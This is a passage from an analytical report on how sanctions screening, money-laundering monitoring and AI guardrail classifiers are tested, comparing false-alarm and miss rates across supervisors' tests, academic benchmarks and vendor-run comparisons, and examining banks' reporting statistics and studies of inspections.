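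But later results could have looked better for other reasons. If the FCA started with the firms that worried it most, results would improve even if no firm had changed anything. Firms also had more time to adapt to the many new sanctions of 2022, and vendors may have been improving their products anyway. Some firms may have tuned their systems to the kinds of names they expected in the test. The FCA could separate these explanations by testing the same firms twice, with new names the second time, and comparing them with similar firms it hadn't tested before, but it hasn't published anything like that.

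The Swedish report roughly compares Swedish institutions with 75 financial institutions in other countries that subscribe to continuous testing of their systems. In customer screening, the subscribers caught 89.5% of altered names, against 63.9% in Sweden. Excluding the four Swedish banks with the disputed results would raise the Swedish average only to about 72%. In payment screening, the two groups were almost level, at 89.4% and 88.4%. Finansinspektionen warns against drawing firm conclusions, since the groups differ in country and type of institution. Firms that pay for continuous testing are also likely to be more careful in other ways.

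Supervisors often buy these tests, too. The FCA built its own tool, but Finansinspektionen hired an outside firm, and AML Analytics (2026) says it has tested over 1,700 systems at more than 1,000 regulated firms in supervisors' reviews since 2014. The company also sells testing tools to regulated firms, so a bank can practise with the company that may later examine it. That practice could help the bank find real faults or help it learn the test. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), which tested 30 institutions with exact and altered names, says in its report that it expects all institutions to "meet global benchmarks". If banks start aiming for a benchmark like this, it matters a lot whether the names in the test keep changing.

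The biggest limitation for the market is that the British, Swedish and Finnish supervisors haven't published which vendors' products did badly. Each tested firm learns its own results, and the supervisor learns which firms to worry about, but a bank choosing a new system doesn't learn which one to buy. Good vendors therefore gain few new customers from these tests. Supervisors have a decent reason not to name products, because the results depend on each bank's settings as well as the product, and a ranking could make a vendor look bad for its customers' mistakes. They could avoid this problem by testing each product at its default settings and publishing those results separately.

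### Testing for money laundering with invented data

Transaction monitoring is harder to test than sanctions screening because there is no official list of launderers to draw test cases from. The FCA instead makes artificial data and plants examples of laundering in it.

*Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FCA created an entirely synthetic dataset with the Alan Turing Institute, the consultancy Plenitude and Napier AI, a maker of detection software. The team started with anonymised data from British retail banking. Experts defined known laundering patterns, such as payments kept just below a reporting limit, quick transfers through several accounts, and money sent through intermediaries back to its source. The team varied these patterns so that they wouldn't all look alike. A statistical method called AIM then generated the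 synthetic data, adding controlled randomness so that nobody could trace a record back to a real customer.

AIM generates each transaction independently, but laundering usually involves a sequence of transactions. The team therefore selected synthetic accounts and built the laundering patterns around them. When it tried standard detection methods on the data, some patterns were easier to detect than others. The team wanted this variation because a test can't help anyone choose between products if they all pass or all fail.

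The data could make competition fairer. A new vendor usually can't get real bank data until it has a bank as a customer, and may struggle to win that customer without evidence that its product works. With planted laundering, it can show how many of the known cases it found and how many innocent accounts it flagged. A buyer could compare several vendors on the same data. (Napier AI helped to make the data, so it would have an unfair advantage in any such comparison.)

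A good result would still be fairly weak evidence of how the product would perform at a bank. The dataset contains only patterns that experts already know about, and launderers change their methods. It also has oddities, including customers with unusually many accounts, inconsistent branch codes and strange currency data, and a product might learn to treat one of these as a sign of laundering. Precision would depend on how much laundering the team planted, which Gosland and colleagues don't report. It could fall sharply at a bank where laundering is rarer than in the dataset.

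Gosland and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They warn that firms could tune their products to the planted patterns without getting better at detection overall, and that good results could give false confidence if firms neglect testing on live data. They recommend updating the test data regularly and using it alongside other evidence.

The first vendors were due to try the data at an FCA event called a data sprint. Applications closed on April 26, 2026. The FCA's page still lists the event as upcoming and gives no results, so it is too early to say whether tests using the data can distinguish good monitoring products from bad ones.

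## What tests of AI guardrails have found, and who ran them

The British, Swedish and Finnish supervisors tested screening systems with each bank's own settings. Most published tests of AI guardrails instead measure the product on its own, at settings the tester picked. The testers are academics, companies that sell guardrails, and commercial testing firms. Quite a few of them have something to gain from the result, which doesn't make their numbers wrong but can influence what they choose to measure.

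### Academic tests

The test Hu published in September 2026 is the easiest to interpret because it counts false alarms and misses separately. The earlier example of one million conversations used its error rates. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and kept the datasets' labels. Two recent language models then relabelled 150 of the items without seeing the original labels. Their labels closely matched those in most of the datasets, but much less so in Aegis.

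The table compares four dedicated guardrails with the average of six general-purpose language models that Hu asked to do the same job. It leaves out one dataset about everyday morality, which guardrails aren't designed to judge.

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
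| ShieldGemma (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis (Nvidia) | 18.7% | 16.7% |

All four guardrails raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlaps with the test datasets of the same names.

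Some general-purpose models were far from the group's average. Across all seven datasets, Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo 2 missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu ran as an extra comparison, had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%, so a general-purpose model can be a decent filter. The wording of the question can also change the results considerably. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma 2's false alarms on one dataset fell from 25% to 6% and its misses rose from 12% to 30%.

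All four guardrails date from 2024, and most of the general-purpose models are about as old. Meta has since released Llama Guard 4. Hu's results are therefore better evidence about how guardrails fail than about which one to buy now.

Kang and colleagues tested commercial services that Hu left out, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Their 2025 test has over 100,000 items in eight fields, from social media to finance and law. They collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models with weak safety training write messages that broke each rule. For the harmless half, a model usually made small edits to a harmful message to make its purpose innocent, so many of the harmless items closely resemble the harmful ones.

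At default settings, Azure caught 12.7% of the harmful items from messaging and posting platforms and none of the financial ones. Amazon's service caught 27.9% and 53.0%, respectively, and WildGuard caught 85.1% and 77.1%. Azure missed the financial items mostly because Microsoft didn't design the filter's four standard categories to cover requests such as help with insider trading. The result doesn't mean the classifier is broken, but the filter is a poor choice for a stockbroker's chatbot.

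Azure did poorly on some content within its own categories too. For hate speech on Instagram, its F1 score was 33%, compared with 60% for Amazon and 85% for WildGuard. F1 is a common way of combining precision and recall (the share of harmful items caught) in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high, but it can mislead. If half the items are harmful, a filter that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. Only six of the 19 guardrails scored higher than that on messaging and posting platforms, though most of the other 13 would still be more useful to a deployer than a filter that blocks every message.

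Virtue AI, the security company that employs two of the researchers, also helped fund this work. None of the 19 guardrails was Virtue AI's, but a company that sells AI security can benefit when well-known guardrails do badly.

Choi and colleagues had a more direct interest, because they built both the test and one of the guardrails in it, ExpGuard. They tested whether filters work on the specialised language of finance, medicine and law. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, so a general filter may not flag a request to hide one. The researchers collected technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write prompts about them, and had three other language models label the results. KakaoBank, a South Korean bank, funded the work and employs several of the researchers. Researchers with banking experience checked the finance labels,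 but no experts checked the medical and legal ones.

On the 2,275-item test, ExpGuard's F1 score for prompts was 93.3%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, 14.1% for Azure and 0.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. When the researchers retrained ExpGuard without its specialised data, which they had created in much the same way as the test data, its score fell to 85.3%. So nearly all of its lead over WildGuard came from training on material that resembled the test. A bank might want that training if its customers write prompts like those in the test. On six public datasets, ExpGuard led WildGuard by only 1.5 points on average.

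Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt the researchers present as harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting on different platforms at once. They note that this isn't always illegal, though many platforms forbid it. A guardrail that allows the question would count as missing harmful content, even though plenty of deployers would be happy for their chatbot to answer it.

### Tests by sellers

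*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) compared DKnownAI Guard with products from Amazon, Microsoft and the security startup Lakera. DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures. The researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, the company behind DKnownAI Guard.

| | Harmful items blocked (of 852) | Harmless items allowed (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
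| DKnownAI | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| Amazon | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

There is no particular reason to doubt these counts, but the company chose the data, the labels and the rules for what counted as a block, and each choice could have changed the ranking.

The items came from eight public datasets in which every item was originally labeled harmful. The company's reviewers checked a sample of 1,018 and judged that 166 posed no real threat. All 166 are borderline cases, which cause more false alarms than ordinary messages, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the data, not to the guardrails, but in their conclusion they treat Azure's result as evidence of a common deficiency in guardrails.

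The labels matter because some margins are small. DKnownAI beat Amazon on harmless items by 150 to 149. Amazon would have come first if the reviewers had instead labeled as harmful two items that Amazon blocked and DKnownAI allowed. Li and colleagues don't report how many people reviewed each item or how often reviewers agreed. On harmful items, DKnownAI's lead over Lakera is ten out of 852, which could easily be luck, but its lead over Amazon and Azure is too large for that.

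The test counted any Azure severity score above zero as a block, which is stricter than Microsoft's default. At the default setting, Azure would probably have raised fewer false alarms and missed more harmful items. For Lakera, the test counted only high-confidence detections. Including less confident ones might have put Lakera ahead of DKnownAI on harmful items, but with more false alarms.

A seller can gain a lot from such choices without reporting a single false number. Suppose two vendors sell the same classifier. At a sensitive setting it catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. At a cautious setting the figures are 80% and 3%. One vendor runs its own copy at the sensitive setting and its rival's at the cautious one, on 800 harmful and 200 harmless items. It can truthfully report that its product got 930 items right and the rival's only 834. But in 10,000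 real conversations, 100 of them harmful, the "winner" would make 1,490 mistakes and the "loser" 317. (The winner would still miss fewer harmful conversations, 5 against 20, so a buyer might have good reasons to prefer that setting. It just wouldn't need to change vendors to get it.)

IBM bases its claim to have a good guardrail on GuardBench, a benchmark that researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built from 40 datasets. Five of the datasets were new, and the items are in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In 2025 IBM Research reported that its Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, while the models from Nvidia and Meta in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. Several of IBM's entries were versions of the same model, so six places are less impressive than six different products would be.

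IBM didn't choose GuardBench's data or labels, so this result is much better evidence than a seller's own comparison. But IBM publicised the result, and a company in 15th place probably wouldn't have. Granite Guardian was also among the best performers in the test by Kang and colleagues, who have no obvious stake in IBM's success. They point out that GuardBench inherits the weaknesses of the datasets it combines.

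One such weakness is that vendors can train on public datasets, deliberately or by accident. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces another new guardrail, marks two of the scores for Nvidia's Nemotron guardrail with a warning about leaked test data. Those scores, both on one dataset, were 87% and 86%, while Nemotron scored 68% to 72% on three other datasets in the comparison.

### Commercial testers

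Commercial testers don't have to publish their test cases. NSS Labs, which tests security products, has written a method for testing "AI Protection Systems", its term for guardrails and similar controls outside the model. NSS Labs says vendors don't see all the test cases in advance.

Some of the companies helping NSS Labs with its guardrail testing sell guardrails themselves. NSS Labs published a white paper on the testing in March 2026 with support from AWS, Microsoft and the security company F5 (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). In it, NSS Labs argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests, but the paper sets out a framework and doesn't compare products. NSS Labs named Keysight, a maker of test equipment, as lead partner for the new test. It invited both vendors and customers to comment on the draft method by May 15 and to take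 part in the test programme.

A buyer should ask whether the tested vendors pay the tester and whether they can keep a bad result private. Consulting vendors is still sensible, because they know a lot about how guardrails fail. For a different kind of security product, NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) announces one company's score of 98.85%, but a reader can't tell from a release about one product how its rivals did. If vendors can withhold bad results, buyers face the same problem as investors who see only the best of several credit ratings.

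SecureIQLab, another testing company, says it pays for all of its guardrail tests. BriefGlance's *AI Firewall Security Validation Initiative to Disrupt Vendor Claims* describes a plan to test products from up to 20 vendors in 32 scenarios and publish the results before the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Funding the tests itself removes an obvious conflict of interest, though SecureIQLab must still eventually earn money from someone. The method also marks products down for blocking a threat without recording it. This suits security teams that want to know about attacks, but it means part of the score is for producing records.

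The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has gone further in publishing comparisons, but so far only for models, not for separate guardrails. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on December 1, that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, and a public leaderboard shows the results for named models. A similar leaderboard for guardrails would be useful to deployers, especially if it reported separately how often each guardrail misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones.

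### The same product in different tests

The next table shows the share of harmful items that four products caught in three of the tests.

| Test | Azure | Amazon | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, messaging and posting platforms | 12.7% | 27.9% | 49.4% | 85.1% |
| Kang and colleagues, finance | 0.0% | 53.0% | 49.0% | 77.1% |
| Kang and colleagues, cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 69.8% | 86.2% |
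| Hu, six public datasets | – | – | 65.5% | 89.1% |
| Li and colleagues, eight public datasets | 83.9% | 87.2% | – | – |

Azure's results range from 0% to 84%. Some of the difference comes from settings, because Li and colleagues counted every severity above zero and switched on Microsoft's separate detector for attacks. The choice of data matters at least as much. Using the same method throughout, Choi and colleagues found that Azure's F1 score for prompts ranged from 5.3% on one public dataset to 80.6% on another. The second dataset, from OpenAI, uses harm categories much like Azure's, which probably explains the high score.

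When testers use the same data, they can get nearly the same result. Choi and colleagues measured an F1 score of 76.4% for Llama Guard 3 on prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports 76%. So the disagreements in the table probably have more to do with the testers' choice of test data than with careless measurement.

The products' ranking looks steadier than their scores. Amazon beat Azure in every row where both appear, and WildGuard beat Llama Guard 3. But the table doesn't include false alarms, and WildGuard tends to raise more of them. Its F1 and recall in the first row suggest it wrongly flagged at least a third of the harmless items.

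The order can also reverse when a tester uses a different measure. Choi and colleagues rated Azure above OpenAI's moderation service on average, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's at 88.0% and Azure at 80.0% on general English prompts. It used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a filter's precision across all possible thresholds, while F1 reflects only one threshold. OpenAI's classifier is probably good at ranking messages by how harmful they are, but its default threshold is too high for Choi and colleagues' data. A deployer that set its own threshold might get much better results than the F1 score suggests. Tasawong and colleagues similarly found that F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, far below the usual 0.5.

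Buyers can't assume that a newer or larger version is better. Llama Guard 4 did slightly better than Llama Guard 3 on Kang and colleagues' Instagram items, with an average F1 of 60.5% against 57.5%, but worse in Tasawong and colleagues' test, both in English and in other languages. Kang and colleagues also found that the smaller of two Granite Guardian models had a higher average score than the larger one. Commercial services are even harder to judge from old tests because their classifiers keep changing.

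### Other languages and ordinary traffic

Tasawong and colleagues tested guardrails in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. For the general part of the test, they translated 600 prompts and responses from existing English datasets, and bilingual speakers corrected the translations. All four commercial services did worse in the Southeast Asian languages. Azure's score for prompts fell by 5.5 points, Google Model Armor's by 6.6, OpenAI's by 9.7 and Lakera's by 9.8. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages for guardrails in general.

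Scores fell much further on requests for content that breaks local taboos, even when the requests were in English. Azure scored 37.6% on these. Local annotators often disagreed about whether an item was harmful, for example when it criticised the Thai royal family, and the researchers counted disputed prompts as safe. This may explain part of the drop, because having fewer harmful prompts in a test tends to lower the score of any imperfect filter. Some of the researchers work at AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, one of the best-scoring models in the test.

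The gap between languages varies by guardrail. In a comparison using only attacks, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 71% in English and 60% in Russian, while a guardrail called YuFeng-XGuard caught about 90% in both. Deployers with users in several languages can therefore choose a guardrail with a smaller gap, but they need results for each language to do so.

There is much less evidence on ordinary traffic. The closest data in these tests is ToxicChat, a 2023 dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot. In Choi and colleagues' results, WildGuard's F1 averaged 84.2% across six datasets but was 70.7% on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3 averaged 78.9% and scored 53.7% on ToxicChat. Harmful messages are probably rarer in real conversations than in most test sets, and this alone lowers precision and therefore F1. It's hard to say how much of the drop is due to this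 and how much to messier language.

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a guardrail that had a precision of 73% and a recall of 69% on deliberately difficult items. The paper warns readers not to treat these as rates for real traffic, which remain unknown. The same warning applies to most of the other scores. None of the tests measured how much harmful content a guardrail missed in a deployer's own unfiltered traffic. Scores on fixed test sets can also overstate protection against people who adapt their messages to get past a filter.

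### Choosing a filter with these results

A small company buying a filter for its companion chatbot can use the published tests to rule out some products for some purposes. Azure's standard categories won't stop requests for help with financial crime, and several guardrails are weak in languages that the company's users may speak. The company could also shortlist WildGuard and Granite Guardian, which each did well in tests by more than one group with no obvious interest in their success, though the tested versions are now old.

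The company can then test a newer product itself, because Hu published the list of items, the code and every model's decision on every item. It can run the product on the same items and compare its mistakes with those of the older guardrails. Hu's results are also a reason to check whether the product reports how confident it is, which many commercial services don't. When a human reviewed the half of the items that a general-purpose model was least sure about, the error rate on the remaining half was lower for every model. For the best model, it fell from 13.6% to 4.4%.

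The company still wouldn't know the filter's error rates on its own traffic, or how the filter performs on the harms that California's SB 1119 lists. None of the testers built their test items around simulated romance, excessive flattery or discouraging a child from taking breaks.

A company could measure its filter's false-alarm rate with fairly little work by running a few thousand ordinary conversations through the filter and reading the ones it flags. Measuring the miss rate takes much more work. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the company would have to read 10,000 to find about ten harmful ones, which would take more than 300 hours at two minutes each. Ten is also too few to distinguish a filter that catches 90% of harmful conversations from one that catches 70%. A vendor could pool a large enough sample from its customers, with their permission, but it has little reason to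 publish a bad result.

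## What banks' alert figures and studies of inspections show

Testing software with planted names takes effort, but a bank learns from simply running it how many alerts it raised, how many ended in a report to the authorities, and how often the police came back with questions. These figures show how much work goes into each result, but they measure false alarms badly and don't measure misses at all. Critics of the rules still often quote them as proof that almost all of the software's alerts are false alarms.

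### From 16 million alerts to a few police inquiries

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* gives the results of a survey of 19 American banks about their work in 2017. The institute lobbies for large banks and wanted the survey to help change rules it called "outdated and misaligned", so it had a reason to highlight waste. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. They had more than 14,000 people working on money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it, which comes to $150 per alert. (The money also covered 5.2 million routine reports on large cash transactions, among other things, so an alert really cost less.)

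Some of the banks recorded questions from law enforcement. At the median bank among them, investigators followed up on 4% of the suspicious activity reports.

Multiplying the two figures suggests that only one alert in 625 leads the police to contact the bank, but this isn't the software's precision. An analyst may wrongly close an alert, so that the bank misses a crime the software had flagged. Several alerts about one customer can end up in a single report. Investigators can read a report in a national database without contacting the bank, and they may not pursue a good report because they lack staff. These problems can make the figure too low, but it can also be too high, because a question from the police doesn't prove that the customer did anything wrong.

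In the survey, investigators followed up an average of 0.44% of the routine reports that banks must file on any cash transaction above $10,000. The median rate for suspicious activity reports was about nine times as high, though a median and an average aren't directly comparable. A banker's suspicion therefore seems to be somewhat informative, unless investigators simply look at those reports first.

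The sanctions figure is more extreme. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks had no true customer matches. The institute seems to have divided the matches by everything the banks screened, not by the number of alerts. In that case the figure mostly shows that American banks rarely come across people under sanctions. Suppose a bank screens 25 million names and finds ten true matches, which is the same 0.00004%. If its software raised 1,000 alerts, the software's precision was 1%. If it raised a million, its precision was 0.001%, which is much worse.

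### Firms that have found nobody since 2022

British figures are similar. In 2024–25, 70% of the firms that sent the FCA a financial crime return used automated screening, and 81% screened their customers repeatedly. Among these firms, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none in the payments they screened. (The FCA's wording leaves it unclear which of the two groups the percentages describe.)

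A firm might find nobody because it has no sanctioned customers, because its software missed them, or because an analyst dismissed a correct alert. The 95% can't separate these explanations. In this invented example, every firm has 10,000 customers and analysts make no mistakes:

| | Good software, few targets | Bad software, more targets |
|---|---|---|
| Customers under sanctions | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
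| Share that the software catches | 100% | 10% |
| Firms with at least one sanctioned customer | 5% | 39% |
| Firms that find nobody | 95% | 95% |

In the second column, more than a third of firms have a sanctioned customer, and most of those firms don't know it. Only a test with known names, like the ones the FCA ran, can show which column applies, so a firm can't judge its vendor by the fact that it has never had a true match.

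Some misses come to light later. Firms should tell the FCA about suspected sanctions breaches that point to weak controls. The most common causes are faulty screening and mistakes in handling alerts. Of the breaches that firms reported in 2025, 35% involved activity from an earlier year, down from 48% in 2024. These figures exclude misses that nobody has noticed. A rise in such reports could mean that screening had become worse or that firms were looking harder for old mistakes.

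### The dispute over whether anyone uses the reports

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) receives the American reports. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million routine cash reports. Officials searched the database 63.9 million times. Federal agencies that had built the data into their own systems made 61.4 million of those searches, and some of these may have been automatic.

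The IRS (2026), the American tax authority, announced that its criminal investigators had searched the data in 94% of their cases. Guy Ficco, the head of the criminal division, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right". "Often" seems overstated given FinCEN's own figures, which show that reports from financial institutions or other businesses started 11.7% of the investigations that the division opened. About nine in ten of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report.

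Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, concludes that the system doesn't work. Anthony writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and wants to abolish the law behind the reports. The 275 in the title is an estimate for the IRS alone, one of 464 agencies that can search the database. It assumes the IRS opened 2,631 investigations in 2025, the average of earlier years. Applying FinCEN's 11.7% to that number gives about 308 investigations, of which about 275 would have begun with a suspicious activity report. The title compares cases that began with one kind of report to the total for all kinds, most of which are routine cash reports.

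Anthony is right, though, to separate reports that start an investigation from reports that investigators look up later. If banks mainly help with suspects the police already know, the police could ask for the records when they need them. FinCEN also reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports, but doesn't say how many cases began with a report. A tie can be very loose, since two-thirds of the main suspects in new IRS cases had a routine cash report in the database, which banks file whether or not they suspect anything.

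User opinions don't settle the matter either. About 1,400 people with access to the database answered a FinCEN survey, and 91% of those who search it called the results valuable. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful. Respondents also don't pay for the reports, so they have no reason to want fewer of them.

None of these figures measures the share of suspicious activity reports that were worth filing. The closest is FinCEN's table for five FBI programmes, which covers about 20,000 reports on people under investigation, or roughly 0.4% of the year's total. This is a low estimate of the useful share because it leaves out every other agency and any report that becomes useful in a later year.

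### Italian banks before and after an inspection

Operating figures also can't show what makes a bank report more, or whether the extra reports are any good. Finding out requires comparing banks that came under pressure with similar banks that didn't. Gara and colleagues did this with data on 736 Italian banks from 2012 and 2013, when the authorities inspected 325 of them on site. The researchers work at the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports. These two bodies also carried out the inspections, so the researchers were partly judging their own employers' work.

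They used a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (after − before, at inspected banks) − (after − before, at uninspected banks)

"Before" is the quarter before the inspection and "after" is the quarter after it. Subtracting the change at uninspected banks removes the effect of anything that changed all banks at once, such as a new kind of fraud. The researchers gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, type, earlier reports and past compliance.

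On average, an inspection led to 3.6 more reports per bank per quarter, an increase of 18%. This average is a poor guide to individual banks because they vary so much in size. Banks filed a mean of 20 reports a quarter but a median of two, and the effect of an inspection was several times larger at big banks than at small ones.

The researchers measured the quality of each report by the intelligence unit's risk rating. An algorithm and the unit's analysts together assign a rating from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as high risk. The table shows the extra reports per quarter. The last two columns split the effect by whether the authorities then took any action against the bank.

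| | Any inspection | Inspection without action | Additional effect of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Reports the unit rated low risk | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Reports the unit rated high risk | 1.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The rows come from separate estimates, so they don't add up exactly. The effects in the middle column are too small to distinguish from chance. An inspection that ended without consequences may have changed very little, perhaps because the bank took this as a sign that it was doing enough.

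High-risk and low-risk reports rose by similar amounts, and the share of high-risk reports didn't change by more than chance could explain. This is the main evidence against the fear that pressure produces only useless reports. It is also indirect evidence that banks had probably been overlooking some high-risk cases, since they suddenly found more among much the same customers.

After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high risk and only 7% more that they rated low risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either had started looking harder for risky transactions or wanted to give that impression. The unit's own ratings showed no clear change in the mix, which gives some support to the second explanation.

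The authorities in the study didn't choose banks at random, and although the researchers adjusted for many differences, they couldn't rule out hidden ones. Banks that faced action may also have had more to correct. A high rating from the unit doesn't mean that a report led to a conviction. The study also can't show what very large fines do, because "action" covered everything from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Takáts's model predicts that moderate penalties improve reports and excessive ones make them worse, and Italian banks may have faced only moderate ones.

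### What happened when Italy asked banks to use their judgement

In 2009, Italy changed its rules to make banks judge the risk of each customer and transaction instead of applying standard criteria, partly to reduce false alarms. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examined the next four years and concluded that false alarms had probably increased.

Their argument is about the banks' threshold, which is how much evidence a bank requires before it reports somebody. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers estimated it for each Italian province by comparing the number of reports with the number of crimes that produce money to launder, such as fraud and drug trafficking. More reports per crime counted as a lower threshold. On this measure, the threshold fell every year from 2009 to 2012. The method is a bit circular, because any rise in reports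 without a rise in crime will look like a lower threshold, even if banks have become better at spotting launderers.

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues measured false alarms by the share of reports that the intelligence unit dismissed. It rose from 7.5% of the reports the unit analysed in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2011. The early rise fits the "crying wolf" story, but the later fall doesn't, because the banks' estimated threshold was still going down. The researchers attribute the fall to a new computer system at the unit. If a computer system can reduce dismissals that much, the dismissal rate partly measures how the unit works, so the rise in 2009 is weaker evidence about the banks.

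The researchers had no data on misses, so they inferred from a theoretical model that misses had decreased. This inference is shaky because it assumes that recorded money laundering fell where banks demanded more evidence. The researchers write that it did, but their table of results shows it rising slightly.

The two Italian studies can both be right, because banks in general may have filed reports based on weaker evidence after 2009, while the banks that inspectors visited in 2012 and 2013 had good cases left to find.

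### Small Dutch fines and large American ones

The Netherlands and the United States also moved from fixed criteria towards banks' own judgement, with opposite results. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) attributes much of the difference to fear of punishment.

| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reports | 50,631 (2005) to 25,093 (2007) | 163,000 (2000) to 649,000 (2007) |
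| Penalties for not reporting | At most €150,000 | $24–80 million in four cases |
| Yearly convictions for laundering per million people | About 15 | About 3 |

The Dutch figures leave out money transfer firms, which reported huge numbers of tiny transactions. Dutch banks filed only 5,900 reports in 2007, and the country's intelligence unit judged 48% of them suspicious enough to pass on. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007 while the number of reports fell.

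Takáts would predict this pattern of low fines and few but useful reports. But a comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of fines. In 2005 the Netherlands also raised the threshold above which banks had to report certain transactions automatically, from €10,000 to €15,000, which alone would have reduced the number of reports. The Dutch unit could check each report against police and tax records, so it may have found more suspects in reports of the same quality. The American figure includes only federal convictions. The Dutch conviction rate also looks slightly too high, because 1,200 convictions over six years in a country of about 16 million people is 12 or 13 per million a year.

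Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could simply copy the low Dutch fines, because heavy penalties and lawsuits are so ingrained in its legal system. The Netherlands has since moved closer to the American approach. Its regulators imposed large fines on several banks, and about one in five bank employees there now works on money-laundering checks, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026).

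### Which parts of the "crying wolf" prediction survive

The first part of the prediction, that pressure leads banks to report more, fits the inspected Italian banks, the American banks and the Dutch banks. Dutch banks' reports rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti money laundering checks serious consequences for citizens unknown benefits* (2026). *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the intelligence unit FIU-Nederland, gives a count of 630,461 for 2025.

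But the number of reports also depends on how institutions count payments and what they are told to report, so banks didn't become a hundred times more suspicious between 2007 and 2025. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026, English edition) explains that one bank may report 100 payments as a single item while another reports them as 100 items. Credit card companies made 10,771 reports in 2023 and over 420,000 in 2024, because the central bank had told them to report every kind of fraud, including old cases.

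The second part, that the extra reports are worse, has weaker support. The Italian inspections are evidence against it, at least for moderate pressure. Recent Dutch totals seem at first to confirm it. Institutions of all kinds reported more than 3 million transactions in 2025, and FIU-the Netherlands judged 92,043 of them suspicious, or about 3%, compared with 21% in 2007. The number of suspicious transactions has also fallen, from 180,578 in 2023, according to the unit's *Annual review 2024*. Similarly, Germany's unit received a record number of reports in 2025 and passed far fewer analyses on to other authorities, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026).

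But a unit can pass on less either because the reports are worse or because it has too few people to read them, and the Dutch unit had lost experienced investigators. About half of the transactions it judged suspicious involved people the police had already registered as suspects, so the total depends partly on the police's list. And 51% of all the transactions had neither a sender nor a recipient in the Netherlands.

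The Dutch figures give a better indication of the reports' quality. In 2025, 60% of the reports came from fixed rules, such as one that covers every credit card payment above €15,000, and 40% came from an institution's own suspicion. The unit's breakdown implies that it judged about 6.6% of the suspicion-based reports to be suspicious, compared with about 0.65% of the rule-based ones. Some of the transactions it judged in 2025 may date from earlier years, but timing alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. So a large part of the low-value reporting comes from rules that require it, which is a different problem from banks reporting everything to be safe.

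Fear of the supervisor probably plays a part too. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026) describes how the Dutch central bank put banks with weak controls through long repair programmes with fixed deadlines. These programmes led banks to check customers rigorously regardless of how risky they were. As a result, some mosques, churches and former politicians have struggled to open or keep an account.

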